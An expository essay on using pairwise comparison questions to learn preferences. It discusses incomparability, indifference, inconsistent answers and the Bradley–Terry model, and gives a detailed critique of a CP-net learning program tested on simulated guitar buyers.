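# Pairwise comparison questions for eliciting preferences, with incomparable and inconsistent answers

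## What a pairwise comparison question asks and what its answers can mean

Pairwise comparison is a way to learn what a person prefers by showing her two options at a time and asking which is better. Economists use it to study choice, companies use it to design products, and programmers use it to fit software to its users. The person doesn't have to rate the options on a numerical scale. The learner, which is the person or program that collects her answers, then tries to predict her answers for pairs she hasn't been asked about. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, point out that machine-learning researchers call this procedure active learning.

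Theorists disagree about what it means when a person declines to choose either option, or chooses one today and the other tomorrow. A learner who misinterprets such answers will also draw wrong conclusions about other pairs.

### Outcomes, attributes and orders

Suppose a tenant is choosing among three flats. Flat a has two bedrooms, is forty minutes from her office and costs £900 a month. Flat b has one bedroom, is ten minutes away and also costs £900. Flat c is identical to a except that it is one floor up and costs £950. Each flat is an outcome, a full description of something she could end up with, and the features in the description (bedrooms, commute, rent) are its attributes. An outcome comparison query is a question about which of two different outcomes she prefers. Naming one is a decisive answer. Any other response, from "they're the same to me" to silence, is a refusal until someone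 interprets it. Some questionnaires accept only decisive answers, a format called forced choice.

The question should also specify the respect in which to compare the options. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives the example of two careers that a person cannot compare for well-being but can easily compare for economic security. "Which flat is better?" doesn't specify a respect, so the tenant may use a different one from one question to the next.

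Formal treatments start from a single relation, "at least as good as", and Hamadi and Kaci (2019), in *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, derive three others from it. The tenant strictly prefers a to c if a is at least as good as c and c is not at least as good as a. She is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. The two are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. (The notation is a trap: Hamadi and Kaci write ~ for incomparability, where most economists write it for indifference.)

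Most theories also require transitivity, meaning that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. A transitive relation that covers every pair is a weak order, which is a single list from best to worst with ties allowed. A weak order without ties is a strict total order. A partial order also has no ties between different outcomes, but it may leave some pairs unranked. A person whose ranking leaves some pairs unranked has incomplete preferences.

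Suppose the tenant prefers a to c, where a is the same flat as c at a lower rent, but finds b incomparable to both. These answers are consistent because incomparability is not transitive, as Gerasimou (2016) notes in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*. Indifference is transitive, so if she were instead indifferent between b and each of the other flats, she would also have to be indifferent between a and c, which would contradict her preference for a. Her actual answers fit a simple rule that ranks one flat above another only when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The rule ranks a above c because a has a lower rent and is otherwise the same. Flat b has a shorter commute but fewer bedrooms than either a or c, so the rule does not rank it against them. Transitivity of preference creates no conflict here,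 because it combines two rankings and she has made only one.

### The small-improvement test

The usual way for a learner to tell whether the tenant finds a and b incomparable or equal is to improve one of them a little. Suppose the landlord of a takes £10 off the rent. The cheaper a is better than the old a, so if the old a was exactly as good as b, the cheaper a must be better than b. If the tenant still cannot choose between the cheaper a and b, then the old a and b were not equal.

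The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the preference version of this argument to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a form of it that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The argument's best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better does not settle the choice.

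The test is good evidence against equality, but it may not establish incomparability. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test fails to separate incomparability from vagueness, since it may be indeterminate which of "better", "worse" and "equally good" holds, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ignorance would also produce the same answers. If b is worth £60 a month more to the tenant than a, or £60 less, and she cannot tell which, a £10 discount will not help her tell which is better.

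A limited ability to notice differences can also produce this result. Following an idea of Luce's, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, define a ranking in which a person notices a difference in utility (a number for how good an outcome is to her) only when it exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the old a has a utility of 0, b has 0.6 and the improved a has 1.2. She notices the improvement but cannot rank b against either version of a, even though all three are on one scale. A learner who runs the test therefore knows that the refusal did not mean a and b were exactly equal, but still has to find out what it did mean.

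### What a refusal can mean

If the tenant, asked about a and b, says "I can't choose," she may mean that the flats are equally good. This reading lets a learner infer the most, because whatever beats a also beats b, and every later answer about one holds for the other. Chebotarev and Shamis, in *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, accordingly give each option half a point when a respondent calls them equivalent. But this reading is easy to overuse. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 laboratory subjects pick one or both of two gift-card bundles, and took a choice of both as indifference. Subjects chose both in 16% of the two-option menus, but they did not have the option of choosing neither, so some may have been unable to compare the bundles.

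If she means that the flats are incomparable, the learner cannot assume that a comparison with one also holds for the other. But it can still infer something about how they compare with other flats. Suppose she prefers another flat, d, to a. Then b cannot be at least as good as d, because she would then prefer b to a as well. So she either prefers d to b or finds the two incomparable.

Chang proposes a further possibility, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. The argument uses a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly inferior to Mozart, and therefore comparable to him. Chang finds it implausible that one small step along the row could destroy comparability, so she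 concludes that Mozart is comparable to Michelangelo too.

Parity and incomparability have the same effect on a learner's ranking, and Hamadi and Kaci's definition of incomparability covers both. The difference matters when the learner has to pick a flat on the tenant's behalf. In Chang's view, a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, so the learner could justifiably pick either flat if the two are on a par, but neither if they are strictly incomparable. Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option be no worse than the alternatives, which would justify picking either flat in both cases.

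Or the tenant may lack information, such as whether b is above a nightclub. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of preference, describes gaps like this that more observation or reflection would close in exactly one way. The learner should then record nothing about the pair and has good reason to ask again later. Chebotarev and Shamis leave the entry undefined when a respondent reports no opinion. They also show that one well-known scoring method treats a missing comparison like a defeat, so it can give two options the same score even though one has lost an extra comparison.

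Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that count a as preferred to b only if every ranking compatible with the answers so far places a above b. Such a method can leave a pair undecided merely because the learner has asked too few questions, even when the person has a firm view of the pair.

Last, the tenant may be unwilling to decide. Gerasimou's paper on deferral distinguishes refusing because you can't decide from refusing because neither option is good enough. If the tenant dislikes both flats, the learner finds out how each compares with staying where she is, but not which she prefers. Offering the flats one at a time helps to tell these cases apart. The economist Thomas Schelling once left a bookshop without an encyclopedia because it had two attractive ones. He would happily have bought either had it been the only one there, so dislike can't explain why he bought neither. Fear of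 later regret can also make people put off a choice, and a refusal for that reason is compatible with any ranking of the options.

A single "I can't choose" button records all of these as the same answer. Experimenters have tried to distinguish them by letting people say outright that two options are incomparable, or by checking whether people would pay a little to postpone the decision.

### Must a person choose in the end?

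The completeness axiom of standard economic theory rules out incomparability by requiring a person to rank any two outcomes or judge them equal. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) drops this axiom, which he thought "perhaps the most questionable" of them all, and doubtful even as a standard of rationality. Some comparisons concern situations a person will never face, and others are too complex for her to have an honest intuition. Sometimes she can give rough answers but no exact ones. For example, she may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefer the lottery when the odds are swapped, and be unable to say at what odds she would be indifferent. Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require her to.

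Much of utility theory still holds when a person finds some outcomes incomparable. An outcome she prefers still gets a higher utility, but a higher utility no longer implies that she prefers it. A learner who fits one utility function to her answers will therefore infer rankings that she does not have.

Whatever the tenant tells the learner, she has to live somewhere and will sign one lease, so one could call that choice her preference. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) accepts that she must choose, and gives the decision maker two preference relations. An incomplete relation contains the choices she could justify to others, and a complete one contains the choices she will actually make. The complete relation must respect the incomplete one, and it also ranks the pairs that the incomplete one leaves unranked.

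Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a person offered two bets, one paying 1 if some event happens and the other paying 1 if it does not, when she knows nothing about the odds. She cannot defend either bet over the other, so she treats them as equivalent. Yet she may still strictly prefer a half-and-half mixture of the two, which removes the uncertainty about the odds. They allow preferences to be incomplete only where probabilities are unknown, and assume that she can rank all outcomes she is sure of getting. Their theorems therefore do not cover a tenant torn between space and a short commute, but their distinction between preferences and choices still applies to her well enough. The fact that she must sign a lease shows only that her choices are complete, not that her preferences are. If a question forces her to pick a flat, her answer is good evidence that she would take it but poor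 evidence that she thinks it better.

### Reversals and cycles

The distinction matters most when answers conflict. A reversal is two opposite decisive answers to the same query, given on different occasions. A cycle is a set of decisive answers that run in a circle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, which no transitive ranking can contain.

Forced choice can produce cycles from preferences that have none. If the tenant has to choose between a and b, she may pick b only because she must pick one. She may pick c over b for the same reason, though she still prefers a to c. The learner then records c over b, b over a and a over c. If she acted on those choices in turn, she would trade a for b and b for c, and end up paying £50 a month more for the same flat. Philosophers have long debated whether a theory that permits each step can be right. John Broome answers that someone who takes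 b over a has also turned down everything worse than a, and so should stay with b when c is offered. Real respondents may not follow this rule, so a count of cycles can include some caused by indecision as well as some caused by error.

Reversals also have more than one source. Cailloux and Destercke quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who attributed them to "momentary fluctuation" in how people evaluate things. They give more weight to another kind of instability, because it is systematic. In one experiment, 104 subjects chose directly between two programmes for a polluted beach, and 48% chose the more expensive and more thorough one. Another 170 subjects instead named the figure that would make the two programmes equal to them, and only 12% of their answers implied the same preference. Cailloux and Destercke require a preference to stay the same over time and under irrelevant changes of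 presentation, so they take such shifts as evidence that preferences are incomplete. This definition is demanding, but it explains why averaging more answers to the same wording might not help.

### The Bradley–Terry model and two kinds of error

Learners who want to allow for fluctuation usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, which *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017) credits to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every outcome a utility u and sets the chance that a person picks a over c at

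P(a over c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(c))))

where e is about 2.718. If a has utility 2 and c has utility 1, the tenant picks a with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A lead of 3 would raise that to 95%, and with no lead she picks either flat half the time. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) pins the scale down by making the utilities sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) compares its place among models of paired comparison to that of the bell curve in statistics.

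The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent incomparability. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a person who splits her choices evenly between x and y, and evenly between x and z, but always chooses y over z. They interpret this as indecision about x. Under Bradley–Terry, the even splits imply that all three options have equal utility, which predicts an even split between y and z too, so no utilities can fit her choices.

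The basic model also treats each answer as an independent draw. Someone who errs 27% of the time on a pair will contradict herself about 39% of the time when asked twice, and the majority of three answers will be right about 82% of the time, up from 73% for a single answer. But suppose the tenant has misread the advertisement and believes that c is the cheaper flat. She will name c every time, so repeating the question will reveal no reversal and add no information. If 27% of tenants have made that mistake, the majority of three answers will still be wrong for 27% of tenants. To catch the mistake, a learner has to describe the flats differently or ask about other pairs whose answers conflict with this one.

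The learner can select the other pairs at random or adaptively, using the person's earlier answers. It needs to limit its questions, since ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs. If the person has chosen a over c and c over d, an adaptive learner can skip a against d, because transitivity implies a over d. But if a over c was a persistent error, the skipped question might have exposed it, and random selection will sometimes ask that question by chance. An adaptive learner that relies on Bradley–Terry and selects the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict has a further problem with the tenant. She splits evenly between a and b however often it asks, so it may keep asking about the one pair on which she has no preference to report.

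## Learning a buyer's guitar preferences from comparison questions

A guitar shop may stock far more instruments than a customer can look at, so a program that learned her preferences could save her a lot of time. Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith (2013), in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, describe one that asks which of two guitars she would rather have. It picks pairs at random but can also use her earlier answers to narrow the choice, so random and adaptive selection can be compared. The paper reports tests only on simulated buyers.

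### Preferences that depend on other attributes

The guitars in the example differ in three attributes: body (heavy or light), brand (Gibson or Fender) and colour (gold or red), which makes eight possible guitars. The buyer prefers heavy to light and Gibson to Fender, regardless of the other attributes. Her colour preference is conditional. She prefers gold, except on a light Fender, where she prefers red.

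A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records preferences of this kind as a graph with one node for each attribute. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard version. An arrow from brand to colour means that the buyer's colour preference depends on the brand, so brand is a parent of colour. Each node has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. Body and brand have no parents here, so their tables have one row each. Colour has both as parents, so its table has four rows. Each extra parent doubles the number of rows, so five parents require 32. Guerin and colleagues conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other attributes, and allow at most five parents in their main experiments.

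Each row applies only when everything else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with a remark by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant only that it would be better than a square one of similar height, wood and price. The buyer's preference for a heavy body directly ranks two guitars only if they are the same in everything but body. Other rankings come from chaining these comparisons. She prefers a heavy gold Gibson to a heavy red Gibson, and a heavy red Gibson to a light red Gibson, so she prefers the heavy gold one to the light red one.

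Chains like this rank 22 of the 28 pairs of guitars. One of the unranked pairs is the heavy gold Fender and the light gold Gibson. She prefers the Fender's body and the Gibson's brand, but the network contains no information about how much of one she would give up for the other.

Researchers differ on what it means when the network leaves two guitars unranked. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the buyer has a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and that the network records only part of it. An unranked pair then means only that the network contains too little information. Guerin and colleagues define preference as a strict partial order, so the buyer may have no preference between the two guitars.

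### How the program looks for parents

The program first asks one general question about each attribute, such as "In general, do you prefer a guitar that is red or gold?" The buyer replies that she usually prefers gold. From her replies, the program sets a default preference for each attribute and builds a first network with no arrows.

It then looks for arrows. For each attribute, it first checks whether a table without parents fits her answers to outcome comparison queries. If not, it tries each possible parent alone, then each pair, and so on up to the maximum, p. It considers only parents whose own tables it has already settled, so the arrows never form a circle. With ten attributes and a maximum of five parents, it tries at most 382 sets of parents for each attribute.

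To check a set of parents, the program uses a test from Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009), *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*. Each row of the colour table becomes a variable that is true if gold comes first and false if red does. Each decisive answer about two guitars of different colours becomes a condition. The chosen guitar's colour must come first in either the row that applies to that guitar or the row that applies to the one she turned down, which may be the same row. This is because it should be possible to get from the rejected guitar to the chosen one by improving one attribute at a time, and the colour can change either before the body and brand do or afterwards. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all these conditions is a standard problem called 2-SAT, which a computer can solve in time proportional to the length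 of the list of conditions.

Suppose the buyer says she prefers a light red Fender to a light gold one, and a heavy gold Fender to a heavy red one. A colour table without parents cannot fit both answers. A table with brand as its only parent cannot either, because all four guitars are Fenders. A table with body as its only parent fits both, but it fails if she also says she prefers a light gold Gibson to a light red one. A table with both parents has a separate row for each combination of brand and body, so it fits all three answers.

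The test may reject a set of parents that would account for the answers. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, according to Laing's review of methods for learning CP-nets in *Conditional Preference Networks* (2020).

Almost any table fits one or two answers, so even after a set of parents passes the test, the program keeps asking random questions about the attribute until it has q relevant ones, a number the experimenter sets in advance. If the set of parents still passes, the program settles the table and fills any row that the answers don't determine with the default preference. With five parents and q set to 10, the questions can concern at most 20 of the 32 rows, so the default fills at least 12. The search ends when a complete pass through the attributes adds no parents. Any attribute that the program hasn't settled by then keeps its default table.

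### Three permitted answers, and no second asking

The buyer may say that she prefers one guitar, prefers the other, or can't state a preference. Guerin and colleagues take the third answer as a sign that the guitars are incomparable. They don't consider that she may lack information or be unwilling to decide. Their networks also can't represent indifference, because every row puts one value strictly above the other.

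They had a reason to leave out ties, which can produce contradictions in a CP-net. Suppose a different buyer doesn't care about brand when everything else is equal, but wants a Gibson to be gold and a Fender to be red. To her, a gold Gibson is as good as a gold Fender, and a red Gibson is as good as a red Fender. But she also prefers the gold Gibson to the red Gibson, and the red Fender to the gold Fender. Together, these preferences imply that she prefers the gold Gibson to itself. Boutilier and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that no ranking can satisfy such a network, although her wishes are sensible.

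It is unclear what the program does with a refusal. Guerin and colleagues describe decisive answers as evidence of the buyer's preferences, and the consistency test uses only pairs in which one outcome beats the other. Laing describes a separate 2013 paper in which Allen extended the test to use reports of incomparability and indifference. The extended test records whether each outcome in a pair is at least as good as the other, so a refusal, like a decisive answer, can rule out a table.

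The paper also leaves unclear whether a refusal counts towards q. It defines the evidence count as the number of queries in the program's database relevant to the attribute, and says the database stores the buyer's responses, which suggests that refusals count. But the pseudocode adds the two outcomes to the database "in specified order", and a buyer who refuses to answer gives no order.

Guerin and colleagues expect the buyer to give the same answer whenever she sees the same two guitars, so the program asks about each pair at most once, in either order. It therefore can't observe a reversal, though people do reverse their choices when experimenters repeat questions. Suppose the buyer once chooses a light guitar by mistake when the alternative is the same guitar with a heavy body. This answer contradicts her others, so the program will start searching for parents of body to explain it, although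 body has none. A mistake about colour might not contradict any other answer, because only one pair of guitars tests each row of the colour table directly.

### Why it helps to hold settled attributes equal

A question about an attribute must compare two outcomes that differ in that attribute. For a random query, the program also picks the values of all other attributes at random for both outcomes. For a "random adaptive query", a term from Guerin and colleagues, the program gives both outcomes the same value on every attribute it has already settled. They describe this as a heuristic that may reduce the search, but do not work out by how much.

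A short calculation, which is not in their paper, gives an idea. Suppose there are n attributes with two values each, none of which depends on another, and the buyer refuses whenever each outcome is better in some respect. The program asks about one attribute, and outcome x has the better value on it. On each of the other n − 1 attributes, the two outcomes are equal with probability 1/2, x is better with probability 1/4, and y is better with probability 1/4. The buyer can answer only if y isn't better on any of them, so

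P(decisive answer) = (3/4)^(n−1)

With three attributes she answers 56% of the questions, but with ten she answers only 7.5%. If the program has settled six of the ten and holds them equal, only three attributes besides the one being asked about can vary, and she answers (3/4)^3, or 42%, of the questions.

Given these figures, it matters whether refusals count towards q. With ten independent attributes and q set to 10, if refusals count, the first ten questions yield less than one decisive answer on average, and there is a 46% chance that they yield none. If they yield none, the program would settle the attribute using only the buyer's default preference. If refusals do not count, the program needs about 133 questions to settle that first attribute, which is more than most customers would put up with.

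The total number of questions also depends on whether refusals count. Two outcomes picked for a question about body will differ in brand about half the time, and those questions are also relevant to brand. After ten questions about body, the program therefore needs only about five more about brand, then two or three about the next attribute. If refusals count, the total approaches 2q, or about 20 comparisons, however many attributes there are. Guerin and colleagues mention that an attribute may already have enough relevant comparisons when the program reaches it, but they do not report how many questions the program asked in all.

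Holding attributes equal also leaves fewer pairs to ask about. There are 4^(n−1) unordered pairs of outcomes that differ in a given attribute, because each of the other attributes can take four combinations of values across the two outcomes. An attribute held equal can take only two, so holding c attributes equal reduces the number of pairs to 2^c × 4^(n−1−c). With ten attributes, holding six equal reduces the number from 262,144 to 4,096, which is still plenty. With four attributes, holding three equal leaves only eight pairs, fewer than a q of 10 requires. The program can make up the difference with earlier answers about other attributes, but the paper does not explain what happens if it runs out of unused pairs.

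The simulated buyers refuse less often when attributes depend on one another than when they are independent, because of how the buyers compare outcomes. But many of their answers then depend on a parent attribute and don't help the program learn about the attribute it asked about. For example, a buyer who chooses a heavy gold Gibson over a heavy red Fender may have chosen it for the brand alone. Holding brand equal removes that ambiguity, but it also means the program stops testing the attributes it has settled. If it has wrongly concluded that brand has no parents, its later questions will all show two guitars of the same brand, and no answer to them can correct the mistake.

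### How the simulated buyers answered

Each simulated buyer was a randomly generated CP-net, so the researchers knew the right answers. They varied the number of attributes, the number of arrows and the value of q, and averaged the results over 30 trials. They compared the learned network with the original on every pair of outcomes, or on a sample of 20,000 pairs when there were more than seven attributes.

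When asked a general question about an attribute, a simulated buyer names the value that comes first in most rows of her table, or picks at random if there is a tie. The guitar buyer would say gold, which comes first in three of the four rows. A real person may not know which value she usually prefers. Allen, Siler and Goldsmith, who later developed a different way to learn CP-nets, note that psychologists regard direct elicitation as suspect. A real buyer may also answer with particular guitars in mind. If most of the guitars she sees are light Fenders, she could reasonably say that she usually prefers red.

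Boutilier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of query for comparing whole outcomes with a network. In a dominance query, one asks whether the network implies that x is better than y, which is true if a chain of single improvements leads from y to x. Answering this can take very long, because the problem is NP-complete even for some restricted classes of network. In an ordering query, one asks only whether x could be placed above y without contradicting the network. For any two outcomes, a computer needs only time proportional to the number of attributes to establish that at least one of the two orders is permissible. Boutilier and colleagues suggest ordering queries for a seller who wants to list products in an order consistent with the customer's known preferences.

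The simulated buyers used ordering queries. To compare two outcomes, such a buyer considers each attribute that differs between them but whose ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on) are all the same. If these attributes all favour one outcome, she chooses it. If they conflict, she refuses to choose. Offered a heavy red Gibson and a heavy gold Fender, she chooses the Gibson based on brand alone. Brand counts because it has no ancestors, while colour doesn't count because its parent, brand, differs between the two guitars. With more dependencies, fewer attributes count, so conflicts are rarer. In a network where every attribute depends on all the earlier ones, the first attribute that differs decides the choice, so she never refuses.

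A proof by Boutilier and colleagues implies that a buyer who uses ordering queries is less likely to refuse than one who uses dominance queries. Whenever a dominance query ranks two outcomes, this ordering rule ranks them the same way, and it ranks some other pairs too. On the eight guitars, dominance ranks 22 pairs and the ordering rule ranks 24. One of the two extra pairs is the heavy red Gibson and the heavy gold Fender, which dominance does not rank because no chain of improvements leads from either guitar to the other. So the simulated buyer sometimes states a preference that her network does not contain, when she should have refused. Guerin and colleagues write instead that ordering queries make a buyer more likely to refuse, and they give this as part of the reason their learned networks left so many pairs undecided.

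### What the program learned

The next table gives results for networks with as many arrows as attributes, using random adaptive queries. Each cell shows three percentages, for the pairs on which the learned network agreed with the buyer, disagreed with her, or ranked neither outcome above the other.

| Attributes | q = 5 | q = 10 | q = 15 | q = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 / 3 / 1 | 98 / 1 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 | 98 / 1 / 0 |
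| 6 | 79 / 7 / 14 | 94 / 4 / 2 | 97 / 2 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 |
| 8 | 69 / 7 / 24 | 77 / 3 / 20 | 77 / 2 / 21 | 75 / 2 / 23 |
| 10 | 65 / 4 / 31 | 65 / 2 / 33 | 58 / 2 / 41 | 53 / 1 / 46 |
| 12 | 57 / 2 / 41 | 65 / 2 / 34 | 56 / 1 / 43 | 42 / 1 / 58 |

The learned networks rarely contradicted the buyer. Across all the densities that Guerin and colleagues tabulate, disagreement was at most 13% when q was 5 and at most 4% when q was 10 or more. As the number of attributes grew, the networks instead left more pairs undecided. With 20 attributes and q at 10, agreement was between 50% and 60% and disagreement was below 1%. Undecided pairs are fairly harmless for a shop, since the program can show the customer both guitars.

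Guerin and colleagues summarise their results as agreement of 70–90% or higher for up to ten attributes, given a suitable q. For ten attributes, their published figures support this only in the sparsest networks, where agreement reached 72% with q at 9. In denser ten-attribute networks, the best figures they print are between 62% and 65%, but they print results for only four values of q in those networks.

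The researchers found that a q between 8 and 14 worked best, but the exact optimum is doubtful. With nine attributes, agreement was 70% at q = 9, 81% at q = 10 and 74% at q = 11. Sampling pairs adds an error of less than a percentage point for each network, so jumps this large probably reflect which 30 networks they happened to generate. The best of nine such figures will therefore be high partly by chance.

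The agreement score also leaves out every pair that the buyer refused to rank, so a learned network is not penalised for ranking those pairs. The experiment therefore shows how well the program recovers her preferences, but not whether it can recognise incomparability. The score gives little weight to the tables that are hardest to learn. In the densest network with six attributes, the last attribute has five parents and a table of 32 rows, but it decides only 32 of the 2,016 pairs. If half of those rows were wrong, agreement would fall by less than one percentage point.

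Guerin and colleagues say only that agreement was "slightly lower" with plain random queries, and refer readers to Guerin's doctoral thesis for the figures. Such a small difference is surprising if holding attributes equal can raise the rate of decisive answers from 7.5% to 42%. One explanation is that most of their networks contain many dependencies, so the buyers seldom refused. Another is that refusals do not count towards q. Both versions of the program would then collect the same number of decisive answers, and random queries would require more questions without reducing accuracy. One would need the number of questions asked to tell which explanation is right.

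### Why a higher q made the predictions worse

With ten or twelve attributes, agreement fell as q rose from 10 to 20, although the program had more answers to learn from. In the densest networks with twelve attributes, the share of undecided pairs rose from 33% to 74% as q rose from 5 to 20, while disagreement fell from 13% to 1%. Guerin and colleagues take the drop in agreement as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its data and so predicts new cases badly. That explanation does not fit these figures well, because the simulated buyers made no random errors and an overfitted network should get more of the new pairs wrong.

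The opposite fault, underfitting, would produce this pattern. If the learned network has too few arrows, more attributes count in each comparison and they conflict more often, so the network leaves more pairs undecided without ranking many wrongly. Another of the paper's experiments caused underfitting on purpose by allowing the learned networks fewer parents per attribute than the original networks, which had up to five. With nine attributes, cutting the maximum from five parents to one raised the share of undecided pairs from 37% to 83%, while disagreement fell from 3% to 2%.

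One can even work out roughly what those networks looked like. Suppose that a maximum of one parent lets the program find a single arrow, and that every other attribute keeps a table without parents. The chance that such a network ranks two different outcomes is

2 × [(5/8) × (3/4)^(n−2) − (1/2)^n] / [1 − (1/2)^n]

where 5/8 is the chance that the two linked attributes do not favour y over x, and 3/4 is the same chance for each unlinked attribute. For six, seven, eight and nine attributes this gives 37%, 28%, 22% and 16%. The networks that the program learned ranked 37%, 29%, 22% and 17%. So it had apparently found one dependency and fallen back on the default preferences for nearly everything else.

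A high q may lead to the same result in another way, because the simulated buyers' answers can contradict their own tables and each further question is another chance to collect such an answer. When the buyer chooses the heavy red Gibson over the heavy gold Fender, she does so for the brand, but the consistency test requires red to come first in the row for heavy Gibsons or the row for heavy Fenders. In her real table, gold comes first in both. Once she has also said that she prefers gold on each of those guitars, the correct pair of parents fails the test, and colour may keep its default table.

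That would also explain why the problem appears only with more than six attributes. With six attributes and at most five parents, the program can make any attribute depend on all the others, so it has enough rows to fit almost any set of answers. With eight attributes it can't, and at least 20% of pairs stay undecided in nearly every condition. The paper doesn't report how many attributes were left unsettled at each value of q, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the figures better than overfitting does.

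### Does the learned network fit all her answers?

Guerin and colleagues state that the learned network is guaranteed to be consistent with the original on every question the program asked. Allen (2014) repeats the claim in *Making CP-Nets (More) Useful*. The proof in the 2013 paper shows only that the procedure always ends and that the arrows never form a circle. This guarantees that some ranking of the outcomes satisfies the learned network, but not that the buyer's answers do.

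The guitar example refutes the stronger claim. Neither body nor brand alone accounts for the buyer's answers about colour. If each attribute can have at most one parent, colour therefore remains unsettled and keeps its default table, in which gold always comes first. The network then ranks the light gold Fender above the light red one, although the buyer told the program the opposite. Laing also observes that the network may not entail all the preferences the buyer supplied. She adds that even settled attributes may have inaccurate tables, because the program fills some rows with the default. The claim is reasonable for attributes that pass the test and for the rows that the answers determine.

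### Buyers who make trade-offs

The program could fail to learn a real buyer's brand preference even if she can answer every question and never contradicts herself. Suppose she prefers a Gibson to a Fender when the two are otherwise the same, but cares much more about weight, so she prefers a heavy gold Fender to a light gold Gibson. These preferences fit a single ranking from best to worst. But the consistency test requires Fender to come before Gibson in at least one of the rows that apply to the two guitars, and her other answers put Gibson first in both rows. No set of parents can fix this, so brand keeps its default table, and the search can't use it as a parent for any other attribute.

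The simulated buyers never gave this answer, because they refused whenever body and brand conflicted. Many real customers facing such a trade-off between two independent attributes would name the guitar they want. The program could avoid the problem by asking only about swaps, pairs that differ in exactly one attribute, as some other learners do. Guerin and colleagues allowed any pair because they thought it closer to the decisions people face. They were right, but allowing any pair also exposes a CP-net learner to preferences that a CP-net cannot express.

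The researchers knew they had assumed a good deal about buyers, and wrote that they were still investigating whether CP-nets can model human preferences at all. Two of them later worked with psychologists and other computer scientists on *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling* (Allen, Chen and colleagues), which argues for bringing human subjects into such research. *CP-nets* (Allen, 2016) reports that data on human choices over outcomes with many attributes were not readily available, and describes earlier methods of generating random networks as problematic too.

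In his 2014 paper, Allen planned a version of the program that would let people report indifference or decline to answer. He also conjectured that the program would work despite occasional inconsistent answers, because it is only meant to approximate the buyer's preferences, and he planned experiments to test this. The later method by Allen and colleagues handles noisy comparisons, but only for networks where each attribute has at most one parent, so it could not represent the guitar buyer's preference about colour, which depends on both body and brand.

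## How many questions are needed in theory

Guerin and colleagues used experiments to decide how much evidence their guitar program should collect. Other computer scientists have proved how many questions a learner must ask to be certain of someone's preferences. Some proofs are about CP-nets and use only swaps, in which the two outcomes differ in one attribute. Others are about plain lists of items and allow the answer that two items are incomparable.

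### What a refusal on a swap can mean

A CP-net is complete if every row of every table contains a preference, as in the guitar buyer's network. Suppose a learner offers her a light Fender in gold or red. Both guitars have the same body and brand, so the same row of the colour table applies, and that row ranks red above gold. A complete network ranks every swap, as Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) explain in *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*. It need not rank other pairs, so a person with a complete network can still have incomplete preferences. The buyer's network ranks all 12 swaps among the eight guitars but leaves six of the other 16 pairs unranked.

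If she refuses to choose between a gold guitar and a red one that are otherwise identical, either that row of her table is empty or she has a preference she hasn't reported. She can't be trading off one attribute against another, because the guitars differ only in color.

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) allows empty rows. In its example, the network of a researcher named Susan contains no preference between direct and indirect daytime flights, because she sometimes likes to stretch her legs in a transit airport and sometimes wants to arrive sooner. An empty row predicts that she will refuse to choose, but someone like Susan might give a decisive answer every time she is asked, and the opposite answer a month later.

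### Questions about a pair and questions about a whole network

Koriche and Zanuttini, who first announced their results in a 2009 conference paper, *Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries*, let the learner ask two kinds of question. One is a membership query, which asks whether the first of two outcomes is better than the second, yes or no. "No" may mean that the second is better or that the person prefers neither, so the learner may have to ask again with the outcomes reversed. An outcome comparison query with three permitted answers would distinguish these cases in one question.

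In an equivalence query, the learner presents an entire CP-net, and the person either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a pair that the network does not rank correctly. Few people could check a whole network, but Koriche and Zanuttini suggest that a learner can collect counterexamples by watching what people do. In another of their examples, a domestic robot lays out an evening outfit for Susan, and she changes one item. The two outfits form a swap that the robot's network failed to rank correctly.

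Alanazi and colleagues doubt that equivalence queries have a realistic use in learning preferences. They argue that a shop's recommender system tries to guess the best product for a user, not how she would rank any two products. Susan's correction is a real counterexample, so the objection is too strong when the user corrects the system. It is more convincing when Susan leaves the outfit as it is, because the robot then learns something about that outfit but can't conclude that the rest of its network is right.

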